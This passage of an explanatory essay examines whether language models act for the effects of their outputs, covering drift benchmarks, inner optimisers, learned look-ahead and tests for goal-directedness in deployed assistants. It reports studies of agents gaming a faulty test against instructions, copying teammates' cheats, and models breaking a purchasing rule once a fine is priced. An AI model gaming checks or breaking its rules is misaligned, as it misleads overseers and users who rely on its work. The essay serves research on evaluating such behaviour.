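| Speed | Below its earlier accuracy at least five batches after the drift | Fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, with its reasoning preserved |
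| Effectiveness | 38% of a random guesser's regret; almost the same without drift | 62.7% in the standard setup and up to 99.9% with its reasoning preserved |
| Robustness | Recognised more than half of the replacements' parts but about a fifth of the reversals | Learned many unfamiliar games, none of which changed its rules midway |
| Retargetability | Not tested separately | Worked out a different goal in each game, but never a new goal in the same game |

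GPT-6 Sol's profile is uneven, and averaging it into one number would hide the reversals, which an inspector would probably most want to know about. GPT-6 Astra's profile is impressive, but learning a new game is in one respect easier than adapting to rules that change, because there is no old rule to unlearn.

Robustness and retargetability can be hard to distinguish. In AdaExploreBench, an action leads straight to earnings, with no separate outcome in between, so a drift could mean that the factory now works differently or that the company now wants something different. The best response would be the same in both cases. In the mouse's world, the two are distinct because the ice affects where the mouse ends up and the cheese determines which place is worth reaching. A test of retargetability would have to change only what counts as success and keep the environment the same. Flipping the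 rewards for old attempts comes closer to this, and Qwen-3.5-9B barely responded.

None of these studies includes the cut-off test. A model might do well in AdaExploreBench because it treats each case as a puzzle with a right answer, and it might keep solving the puzzles even without a reward. The probes make this easy because they show the reward for every action, so they resemble labelled examples that the model has chosen for itself. The profiles therefore describe how well models keep up when the effects of their actions change, but not whether they do so because of those effects.

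### Whether missing a change is only a failure of perception

GPT-6 Luna described the rule identically before and after the drift in 65.6% of its episodes. This could mean that it is barely an agent, or only that it failed to notice the change. The causal criterion allows the second explanation in principle, as it does for a mouse that doesn't know someone has moved the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues also treat perception, the amount of information a system has about its environment, as a dimension of agency distinct from adaptation.

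But this excuse could cover almost any failure. Evidence of the change was available even to the thermostat with the modified heater. If we counted every failure to use evidence as a failure of perception, we would have to call the thermostat an agent that hadn't perceived the change.

If the software deletes all trace of a change before the model can read it, the model's failure to respond is not evidence of whether it would adapt. The product as a whole has failed to detect the change, but the fault is in the context manager. AdaExploreBench removes part of the evidence by deleting old cases by default, but it leaves the falling earnings in view.

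In other episodes the evidence was available but the model didn't look for it. Perception and agency can't be cleanly separated in these cases, because looking is an action. A probe earns nothing and is useful only if it improves later choices. A model that sees its earnings collapse but investigates no more than usual, as GPT-6 Luna mostly did, misses a chance to act for the sake of a later result. That counts somewhat against its agency, even if it would have responded well to the evidence after finding it.

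Failures to adapt are clearest when the evidence is in the context and the model misuses it. Wang and colleagues describe one such failure by GPT-6 Sol in the factory episode. After the drift, it tried two probes that differed only in the output trend, which was falling slightly in one and rising slightly in the other. The payoff for authorising overtime was higher with rising output (0.12) than with falling output (−0.08), while the payoff for a milder action, reordering the queue, was lower (0.51 rather than 0.67), so rising output had become a reason for a stronger response. Yet when the next batch included an order on a line whose output was falling steeply, GPT-6 Sol chose the strongest action and earned −0.33, the worst payoff available. At the end of the episode, it correctly named the number that had become relevant but still gave the old direction for the output trend.

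GPT-6 Sol had perceived the results in the sense that matters for a language model, so this was an error in adapting, not in perceiving. It had still adapted partly, because it had revised another part of the rule correctly. People also keep old beliefs despite contrary evidence, and we usually conclude that they are adapting badly, not that they have stopped being agents.

Telling GPT-6 Luna about the drift in advance would help separate the two explanations for its performance, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. If the model applied the new rule correctly after reading a description of it, its weakness would lie in detecting changes. If it kept applying the old rule, a failure to detect the change could not explain the error.

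## Optimisers learned inside the network

The tests described so far can show whether a frozen model adapts, but not what the network computes when it does. One hypothesis is that training sometimes produces a network that runs its own optimisation process as it reads the context. Such a process would have an objective, but the causal criterion for agency requires an objective that concerns the effects of the model's actions, and not every objective does.

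### What an inner optimiser is

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training algorithms fit this definition because they search through possible weights for ones that reduce the error. Most products of optimisation don't fit it. A bottle cap, for example, is very good at keeping water in a bottle because its designer searched for a way to do that, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

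An inner optimiser is a computation, learned by a network, that searches for or improves a solution to some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that works this way a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", because the training algorithm is an optimiser one level above it. The two optimisers can have different objectives. In one of their examples, developers reward a network for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The network might learn to look for doors or for red things, and the developers couldn't tell which until they put it in a maze with blue doors. Once training ends, the network's behaviour depends on the objective it learned and is no longer affected by the reward.

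Whether a system is an optimiser in this sense depends on its internal structure, while the causal criterion concerns how its behaviour would change, and neither guarantees the other. The transformer in the slot-machine example could be just a table with four rows. Such a table would compare no alternatives and represent no objective, but its choices would still follow the payoffs, and would stop doing so when both arms pay equally. So a system can meet the causal criterion without an inner optimiser, at least in a very simple case.

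A system can also contain an optimiser and fail. A car's navigation device may compare thousands of routes and pick the fastest. If the council closes a street and nobody updates the map, the device keeps sending drivers down it. A network that searches for plans using a model of the world stored in its frozen weights would have the same weakness, unless something in the context could correct the model. (Hubinger and colleagues express a related doubt in a footnote. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one.)

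### A gradient step that changes no weights

The best-understood candidate for an inner optimiser is gradient descent, the method that most training algorithms use. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives weights that make a single attention layer reproduce exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in the context. Attention is the operation that lets a transformer draw on other tokens in its input.

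Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict the number that goes with 3. Gradient descent could fit a line y = wx by reducing the squared error

L(w) = ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)².

The slope of L is (w − 2) + 2(2w − 4) = 5w − 10. At the starting weight w = 0, the slope is −10. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 1 × 3 = 3.

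An attention layer can reach the same answer without computing w. It turns the new input into a query, and each example into a key and a value. It multiplies the query by each key to measure how well they match, multiplies each value by its match, and adds up the results. Here the query is the new input, the keys are the earlier inputs and the values are their labels. The matches are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, and after scaling by 0.1 the layer's output is

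0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 0.1 × 30 = 3.

The two calculations agree because they multiply the same numbers in a different order. For a step size η and a starting weight of zero,

(η Σ yᵢxᵢ) × x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × x).

The left side works out the new weight and then applies it to x. The right side compares x with each example and adds up the labels accordingly. The network's own weights θ determine how the layer forms queries, keys and values, and how large the step is, and they stay the same throughout. (The 2023 paper averages the error over the examples instead of adding it up, so with two examples it would need a step size of 0.2 to predict 3.)

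The examples follow the rule y = 2x, so the right answer is 6, and one step gets halfway there. More layers can take more steps. A layer can subtract from each label the part that the line already predicts, instead of passing a value of w to the next layer. The labels 2 and 4 then become 1 and 2, and the second layer adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining error.

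This construction needs linear attention, a simplified form of attention. Ordinary attention converts the matches into positive weights that add up to one. With the same keys and values, it would return a weighted average of the labels, about 3.9, which is not a gradient step. A weighted sum may also not count as a search. The layer takes a gradient step on an error that it never calculates, so it only loosely meets Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that the objective be explicitly represented.

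### From constructed weights to trained ones

To check whether training would find suitable weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on many random regression problems, each with its own rule. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. When the researchers gave the layer larger inputs than those used in training, its predictions got worse in the same way as those of gradient descent, which is good evidence that the two are the same computation. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant of it that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was less close with ordinary attention.

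Regression problems of this kind reward a network directly for learning from examples, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, therefore trained transformers to continue sequences of numbers. In the simplest sequences, each item s was a fixed transformation of the one before, and the transformation differed from sequence to sequence. The early layers joined each item to its predecessor, which in effect turned the sequence into a list of worked examples. The later layers then fitted a rule Φ to those examples by reducing

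L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{k+1} − Φs_k‖²,

where the sum runs over the items seen so far. Φ exists only in the network's temporary numbers and changes as the sequence grows. Nobody designed the networks to do this, and the same mechanism also let them learn new tasks from examples in the context.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* that training can produce weights that carry out one step of gradient descent on the context. Their proof covers a single layer of linear attention that learns to predict sequences of the same simple kind. Training converges to this solution if the layer's weights start in a particular pattern and the first items of the sequences come from a suitable distribution, such as a normal distribution.

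Zheng and colleagues show that when the first items follow a standard normal distribution, the layer carries out its gradient step but can't recover the true rule, so it doesn't predict the next item correctly. Correct prediction would require a stronger condition on the data. They also prove that without their conditions, the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent.

None of these three papers examines a large pretrained language model. The first hypothesises that in-context learning in general works by gradient descent, but adds that its findings probably explain only a limited part of a complex process. The evidence is therefore very good for networks with a few layers trained on artificial data, but applying it to the models companies deploy is mostly extrapolation.

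### Other accounts of the same behaviour

*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, describes gradient descent and implicit Bayesian inference as two leading accounts of in-context learning. In the Bayesian account, a model uses its prompt as evidence about which hidden task produced the prompt. It may choose the most likely task or average the predictions of all the hypotheses that fit the examples.

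The two accounts can be hard to tell apart. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) again, and imagine a Bayesian who expects slopes near zero and thinks the labels are noisy. If the variance of the noise is λ times the variance of the slopes that the Bayesian expects, the best estimate of the slope is

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ) = 10 / (5 + λ).

With λ = 5, this gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3, the same as the gradient step. If each pair appears in the context twice, the gradient step gives w = 2 and a prediction of 6, while the Bayesian estimate is w = 20/15, which gives a prediction of 4. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the two accounts by varying the pairs in the context, but a single matching prediction does little to show which one is right.

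There may also be no single correct account. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one, and varied the number of chains in the training data. Networks trained on few chains memorised them, then used the context to identify which chain had produced the sequence and retrieved its probabilities. When trained on many chains, networks instead found earlier occurrences of the present state in the context and checked what had followed.

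The general method and memorisation use different circuits, and each has a cruder version that relies only on how often each state occurs. A network can move between these four phases during training. With an intermediate number of chains, some networks first learned the general method and later switched to memorisation.

The memorising networks needed less evidence to make good predictions, but they failed on sequences from chains outside the training data. If something similar happens in a language model, the model could adapt quickly when an environment switches between two conditions it was trained on, then fail when the environment enters a third that was absent from training.

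### An objective that leaves out the effects of the output

If a large language model turned out to run gradient descent on its context, it would have an objective, and its outputs would depend on how well it achieved that objective. But it wouldn't follow that the model chose its outputs for their effects.

In the worked example, the objective L(w) contains the numbers 1, 2, 2 and 4, all of which were in the context before the layer produced its output, 3. The output itself doesn't appear in L. It could be used to open a valve by that number of turns. If someone reverses the valve, so that turning it closes the pipe, the layer still outputs 3 because L hasn't changed. If someone disconnects the valve and doubles both labels, the output rises to 6, although it no longer has any effect. The layer fails the cut-off test because its output depends on the labels and not on what the output does.

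The experiments on gradient descent give no evidence that a language model chooses its words to make later text easier to predict. A model's outputs do become part of its later context, so its past words appear in the objective L, and it could reduce its future errors by writing predictable text. But a gradient step on L changes w while keeping the data fixed. To choose words for their predictability, the network would need a different computation that adjusts its outputs to reduce later errors.

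An inner optimiser of prediction error could nevertheless be a useful part of an agent. Suppose x is the setting of a heater's dial, y is the resulting change in temperature, and the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). After enough steps, the inner optimiser's weight w is close to 2, meaning that each notch adds about two degrees. If another part of the network has the goal of warming the room by six degrees, it can choose the setting 6/w, which is about 3. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools, new pairs enter the context, w moves close to −2, and the same calculation gives a setting of about −3.

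Unlike the thermostat, this system learns what the dial does and uses that knowledge to reach a temperature. It can do so with the same gradient step as before because the pairs now record the system's own actions and their results, and something downstream selects actions by their predicted results. Evidence of gradient descent inside a network does not show that the network meets either condition.

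### Signals of expected reward

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the gradient construction. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes weights with which each layer of a transformer carries out one round of temporal difference learning on a log of states and rewards. If φᵢ is a list of numbers describing state i, and w·φᵢ is the estimated value of that state, then each layer updates the estimate by

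w_{l+1} = w_l + Σ (R_{i+1} + γ w_l·φ_{i+1} − w_l·φᵢ) φᵢ.

The expression in brackets is the temporal difference error, the same kind of signal that DQN used to learn Atari games. It is positive when events turn out better than expected. This objective is closer to what the causal criterion requires, because it involves estimating future rewards. But the update only estimates how good a state is, and doesn't choose an action.

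*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of similar signals in a large language model, Llama 3 70B. The model played a two-step game. It first chose left or right, which led to an "Apple" or "Orange" state but earned no reward. It then chose left or right again and received a reward. A player who considers only immediate rewards has no reason to prefer either option at the first step. Llama 3 70B often learned the best policy over 30 rounds, while a version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance.

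Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's choices with those of three simple models. One learned from temporal difference errors, one used only immediate rewards, and one repeated whatever it had done most often. The temporal difference model fitted best, followed closely by the immediate-reward model. The repetition model fitted worse than chance, which contrasts with Kwon and colleagues' finding that Qwen-3.5-9B mostly imitated the attempts in its log.

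The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. The feature that best matched the temporal difference error had a correlation of 0.58 with it, accounting for about a third of the variation. In versions of the game where the rewards or the effects of the moves changed halfway through, the feature's activity jumped when Llama got a surprising result. Switching this feature off made Llama play significantly worse and less like a temporal difference learner. Switching off the feature with the weakest match did not make Llama's choices less like a temporal difference learner's.

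This is probably the most relevant internal evidence from a large pretrained model. A signal that tracks unexpected results of Llama's own moves also affects its later moves. However, similar signals appeared in two tasks where Llama wasn't acting for a reward. In one, it predicted another player's moves in a grid, and switching off the matching features made its predictions worse. In the other, which had no rewards, it watched a random walk through a network of 15 connected points and guessed the next point. Its features still correlated with the errors that a temporal difference method would make in learning which points tend to follow which.

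The signal may therefore be part of a general method for predicting sequences, which Llama can also use when it plays a game. Demircan and colleagues did not run the cut-off test. It would be useful to tell Llama that its moves no longer affect the rewards and check whether the feature still influences its choices.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports two kinds of neuron that are active while language models reason. "Value neurons" predict the expected value of the model's current state, and "dopamine neurons" track the temporal difference error at each step of reasoning. The paper finds value neurons across several models and datasets, and uses them to predict how confident a model should be. It also uses the dopamine neurons to guide a search for better reasoning. Software outside the network runs this search, so its success doesn't show that the model itself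 uses the signals to choose what to write.

### Looking ahead

Looking ahead brings a network closer to choosing outputs for their effects. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. The network suggests a move in a single forward pass, without an external search program. It is a transformer that treats each square of the board much as a language model treats a token, so the researchers could examine its activity square by square.

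They found that activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice, and that some attention heads carried information from those squares to the squares of earlier moves. A probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to positions up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers several lines of play, which is closer to a search than following one line. Cruz also found that the look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

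A network's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move, even when the look-ahead is correct. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analysis on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to find out whether the look-ahead fails there or something else overrides it. The paper concludes that learned priors, roughly the network's habits about which moves are usually good, override the look-ahead.

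Leela's network also illustrates why having an inner optimiser isn't enough to meet the causal criterion, even if the optimiser's objective concerns the effects of the network's moves. Like AlphaGo's policy network, its only input is the board, so if tournament organisers changed how knights move, it would presumably still look ahead under the old rules. A language model playing from a written description could be given the new rule, but it might not apply that rule when looking ahead.

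Language models can also plan ahead in text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented words that might end that line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with a different rhyming word. When they inserted a representation of another word, the model often wrote a line that led up to that word.

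Changing the planned ending also changed the words before it, which is better evidence that the model chooses outputs for a later result than a good rhyme alone would be. However, that result is part of the model's own text, and the way each word leads to the next stayed the same throughout. A closer test of the causal criterion would change what the words do. For example, a program could replace some words after the model writes them and show the replacements in the context. A model that planned for the finished couplet would then choose different words to get the same rhyme.

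### What adaptation requires a system to know

So far the argument has gone from internal mechanisms to behaviour. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) start instead from behaviour, arguing that an agent able to adapt to many changes must have learned a causal model.

In their set-up, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. The experimenters may intervene on any variable in the environment, or choose at random between several interventions, and they tell the agent what they did. For almost all such decision problems, the agent's optimal decisions across all these changes determine the whole causal structure behind the utility, including the probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model. When the shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

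An observer can work out a probability from an agent's decisions. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a parcel arrived. The courier delivers it with probability p, which the observer doesn't know. The observer tells the agent that a thief will leave the parcel alone with probability r and otherwise steal it, so the parcel arrives with probability rp. The best guess is "arrived" as long as rp is above one half. If the observer gradually lowers r and the guess changes at r = 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Richens and Everitt's proof uses mixtures of interventions in a similar way to recover how all the relevant variables depend on one another.

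The theorem covers only tasks where the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classification. The agent's guess, for instance, has no effect on the parcel. The theorem doesn't cover the mouse on the ice, because the mouse's choice affects where it ends up. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem also requires adaptation to interventions on every variable in the environment, which is far more than any experiment on language models has tested.

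Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem for agents whose actions do change the environment. Their agents pursue goals made up of a series of subgoals. If an agent can achieve goals with up to n subgoals, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, then its choices determine the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

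√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1. One can extract a more accurate model when the goals are longer. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the extracted models were fairly accurate even when the agents failed completely at some goals.

But this theorem, which concerns agents that can take on new goals, assumes that the effects of actions never change. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers agents that can cope with changes in the world, but it assumes that their decisions don't affect that world. Neither theorem quite covers the case relevant to the causal criterion, where actions affect the world in a new way.

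The two theorems also don't imply that an agent searches. Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which means that someone with access to all its decisions could work out the model. An enormous table listing the best decision for every possible change would contain the same information, but an agent using it would look up each decision without comparing any plans. Richens and colleagues likewise say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

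They also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no such model. Such an agent may only have to know which action is best, so an observer can learn very little about the world from its choices. For example, if it always picks the better of two slot-machine arms, an observer can infer which arm pays more often, but not how often either one pays.

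## Testing deployed systems for goal-directedness

An inspector can usually control what enters a deployed product's context and record what it does, even without seeing its weights. The inspector can therefore test the product for goal-directedness, as long as the test lets it keep the log, notes and feedback it uses in deployment. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a tendency to bring about a particular outcome explains a system's behaviour.

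### An assistant that may be seeking high ratings

Suppose an online shop uses a frozen language model to answer complaints about late parcels. The model can send the customer a voucher or explain the delay. Its instructions tell it to be generous with vouchers and don't mention ratings. After each conversation, the software adds the model's choice, the customer's reply and the customer's star rating to a log in the model's context. Customers give either five stars or one star. Of those who get a voucher, 80% give five stars, compared with 30% of those who get an explanation. The model sends vouchers 90% of the time (all figures invented), and inspectors suspect that it does so to earn high ratings.

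The inspectors copy the product, replace the customers with simulated ones and make five changes, each time starting from the same log:

1. They reverse the consequence with notice. A message in the context states that, under a new rating form, customers usually give one star after a voucher and five after an explanation. It doesn't tell the assistant what to do.
2. They reverse the consequence without notice. The simulated customers change in the same way, but the assistant can learn this only from new entries in its log.
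3. They cut the action off from its effects. The assistant still recommends a reply, but a clerk draws lots to decide what the customer gets, and the context explains this. The log records the clerk's choices and the ratings. The inspectors then switch between the old and new customers. To break the tie, every recommendation of an explanation adds a tenth of a star to the recorded rating.
4. They falsify the reward. The software swaps one star and five stars in the log but leaves the customers' written replies alone, so a delighted reply appears beside a single star.
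5. They clear the context, deleting first the log and then the instructions as well.

Psychologists have long used similar tests on animals. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes outcome-devaluation experiments, in which researchers pair a food with an injection that makes the animal ill. A rat that had pressed a lever to get the food should now stop, while a rat that pressed out of habit should continue. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that rats tend to stop after moderate training and continue after extensive training.

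Devaluation changes only the value of the outcome. A rat could pass a devaluation test by combining the new value with a stored prediction of what follows a lever press, even if it could not learn that the lever now does something else. This is a reason to test the assistant by reversing the effects of its actions as well as altering its ratings.

The table lists the expected results for five simple kinds of system. An imitator repeats whatever is most common in its log. A pattern predictor picks whichever action the context pairs with high ratings, whether or not its answer has any effect.

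| Change | Fixed habit | Imitator | Pattern predictor | Instruction follower | Consequence-driven system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal with notice | Vouchers | Vouchers | Probably explanations | Vouchers, unless the notice is worded as an order | Explanations |
| Reversal without notice | Vouchers | Vouchers, as long as they fill the log | Explanations, once there are enough new ratings | Vouchers | Explanations, after some poor ratings |
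| Action cut off | Vouchers | About half of each, like the clerk | Switches whenever the ratings switch | Vouchers | Explanations throughout, for the bonus |
| Ratings falsified | Vouchers | Vouchers | Explanations, unless the friendly replies outweigh the stars | Vouchers | Explanations if it seeks stars, vouchers if it seeks satisfied customers |
| Context cleared | Vouchers | No preference from the log | No preference from the log | Changes only when the instructions go | Relies on what training taught it about ratings |

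The pattern predictor and the consequence-driven system behave the same way in both reversals, so inspectors need the cut-off to tell them apart. They can distinguish a fixed habit from an instruction follower only by removing the instructions. If the instructions had asked for high ratings, the assistant would have had to adapt to consequences to follow them, and it could be goal-directed with a goal that came from its prompt.

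Real products will probably show a mixture of these patterns, so the inspectors need enough sessions to detect partial changes. With 200 independent sessions in each condition, chance alone will rarely move the share of vouchers by more than 10 percentage points.

### Announced consequences and plain orders

The notice of the reversal must not contain an order, because models can respond to an order while ignoring a consequence. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and ranked the outcomes for each model from its choices. The rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome.

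Judges who didn't know what was at stake compared entries written for a high-ranked outcome with entries written for a low-ranked one. Excluding ties, they preferred the entry for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Yet the models could have done better, since entries written when the prompt urged them to try hard won 76.8% of the time against entries written without that appeal.

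These models behaved like the instruction follower in the table. The incentive may also have been unconvincing, since a model has little reason to believe that a sponsor will save lives in return for a good translation. Harmful outcomes did have an effect, as entries that would have funded a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. The models might have been trying to prevent the harm, or they might have reacted to the kind of words they are trained to avoid. A cut-off would help distinguish these explanations too. The prompt could state that the sponsor will fund the cause whoever wins.

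Announced consequences made much more difference in the experiment in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026). Twelve models played a purchasing assistant whose instructions included an environmental rule that large orders must go to certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers set the task in an ordinary workplace chat because models may behave differently if they recognise a test.

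Ten of the twelve models always complied when the rule was worded as a requirement and no fine was mentioned. When the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and that the fine would be $2,400, compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time.

A system that considered only money would break the rule in both cases, since the fine was unlikely and equal to the $2,400 extra cost of complying. Gemini 3 Flash seems to have treated the rule as an order until the prompt mentioned a fine, and then treated breaking it as an option with a price. It also compared costs poorly. When the prompt called certification optional but said that an audit was likely and the fine would be $7,200, it chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time, although the expected fine was far higher than the cost of complying. Inspectors should therefore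 vary the size of an announced consequence to check that a system responds to the size and not just to the mention of a penalty.

### False negatives from an empty context

Many evaluations start a new session for every question. Suppose the inspectors test the shop's assistant this way, without its log, and it sends vouchers in 70% of sessions. They then reverse the simulated customers' reactions and repeat the test. The assistant still sends vouchers at the same rate because nothing in its context reveals the change. The measured response is zero, as it would be for a fixed habit.

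The same assistant might go from 90% vouchers to 20% with the log in place. Both results are accurate for the conditions tested, but only the second shows how the assistant will behave in the shop.

An empty context is still useful as a comparison. If the assistant favours vouchers with nothing in its context, that preference probably came from training. If it stops adapting without the log, the inspectors should restore the log and check that the adaptation returns, in case something else changed between the two tests.

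### False positives from imitation

The reverse error can occur when the software selects successful attempts for a model that imitates them. Suppose staff handled the earlier complaints, sending vouchers and explanations equally often, and the software saves only the conversations that earned five stars. Vouchers make up

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%

of the saved conversations. After the reversal, when vouchers earn five stars 30% of the time and explanations 80%, they make up 27%. A model that copies the proportions in its log will therefore go from 73% vouchers to 27%, even if the log contains no ratings.

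The selection software produced this result, not the model. To test the model, the inspectors can change only the ratings, as Kwon and colleagues did, for example by using ten conversations of each kind in every condition. A model that only imitates the conversations will then send vouchers about half the time, whatever the ratings.

### Agents that cheat after seeing a teammate cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among language-model agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the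 test expected.

Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. When agents could open a record of their teammates' work that contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated. The weights were the same throughout. Testing each agent alone would have missed almost all of this behaviour, and Vaid recommends letting models see the graded work of other agents during evaluations.

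The agents might have cheated because the record showed that cheating leads to acceptance, or because it gave them something to copy. Vaid varied what the agents saw, and the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model tested most, help separate these explanations. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
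|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| Only a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Six honest teammates whose code had failed | 14% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The acceptance sentence is the best evidence that consequences mattered. Agents that saw only that sentence had no cheat to copy, yet far more of them cheated once told what passing the tests would bring. The honest teammates' failures also gave agents no cheat to copy, only evidence that honest work didn't succeed. But "accepted" can also suggest "allowed", and Vaid thinks the label partly acts as permission.

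Copying after a rejection is harder to explain by its consequences. An agent seeking acceptance had little to lose by trying the cheat, since honest code failed too. The penalty in the audit note should have made honesty the better choice, but 68% still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents also learn a method from a teammate's cheat, a piece of code that passes where every correct solution fails. The agents who cheated wrote their own code rather than copying word for word.

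The agents probably cheated partly because their teammates did and partly because cheating was accepted. Reversing the acceptance reduced cheating by 28 points, which shows that the agents responded somewhat to consequences or permission, but most of the cheating remained. None of the experiments made acceptance independent of what the agents submitted. An experiment could do this by, for instance, letting an agent learn that the system would accept submissions by lottery, whatever code they contained. If the agent still cheated at the same rate, it would be following its teammates rather than trying to get its work accepted.

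The behaviour also depended on context. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

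### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

Researchers have proposed several ways to score goal-directedness by degree. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility U than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single decision with k options, their score is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)],

where the predicted policy π_β(a | s) is proportional to exp(β × E[U | a, s]). The number β stands for how reliably the system pursues U. At zero, the prediction is random choice, and as β grows, the prediction approaches the best possible policy. "Maximum entropy" refers to the fact that π_β is the most random policy that achieves a given level of success, so the prediction assumes nothing else about the system. When there are several decisions, the scores add up.

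For example, a mouse that can see some cheese heads towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting β predicts exactly that behaviour, and the score is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

In CliffWorld, a small simulated grid where wind can blow a player off course, a policy that moved at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 for goal-directedness, while one that moved at random half the time scored 0.2. The score also depends on how hard the goal is. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it covered three squares, because more policies succeed at an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it.

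The shop's assistant scores 0.37 for ratings when it sends vouchers 90% of the time. If this is a fixed habit, the assistant will still score 0.37 after the reversal, because the formula allows a negative β and reliably getting bad ratings is as predictable as reliably getting good ones. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. Under that version, the habit goes from 0.37 to −0.37, while an assistant that switches to sending explanations 80% of the time goes from 0.37 to 0.19. Measuring the signed score before and after a reversal therefore distinguishes a habit from adaptation much better than a single measurement does.

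The score is less useful for the cut-off because, as MacDermott and colleagues prove, it is always zero for an outcome the system cannot affect. If the assistant's recommendations have no effect on ratings, a pattern predictor that keeps following the ratings gets the same zero as a system that has stopped, so the inspectors have to look at the recommendations themselves. They also have to choose outcomes other than the text a model writes, because any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score for producing its own output.

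### Using the abilities a model has

A low score for success may mean that a model lacks ability, not that it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's results with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (E[R_actual] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_able] − E[R_random]).

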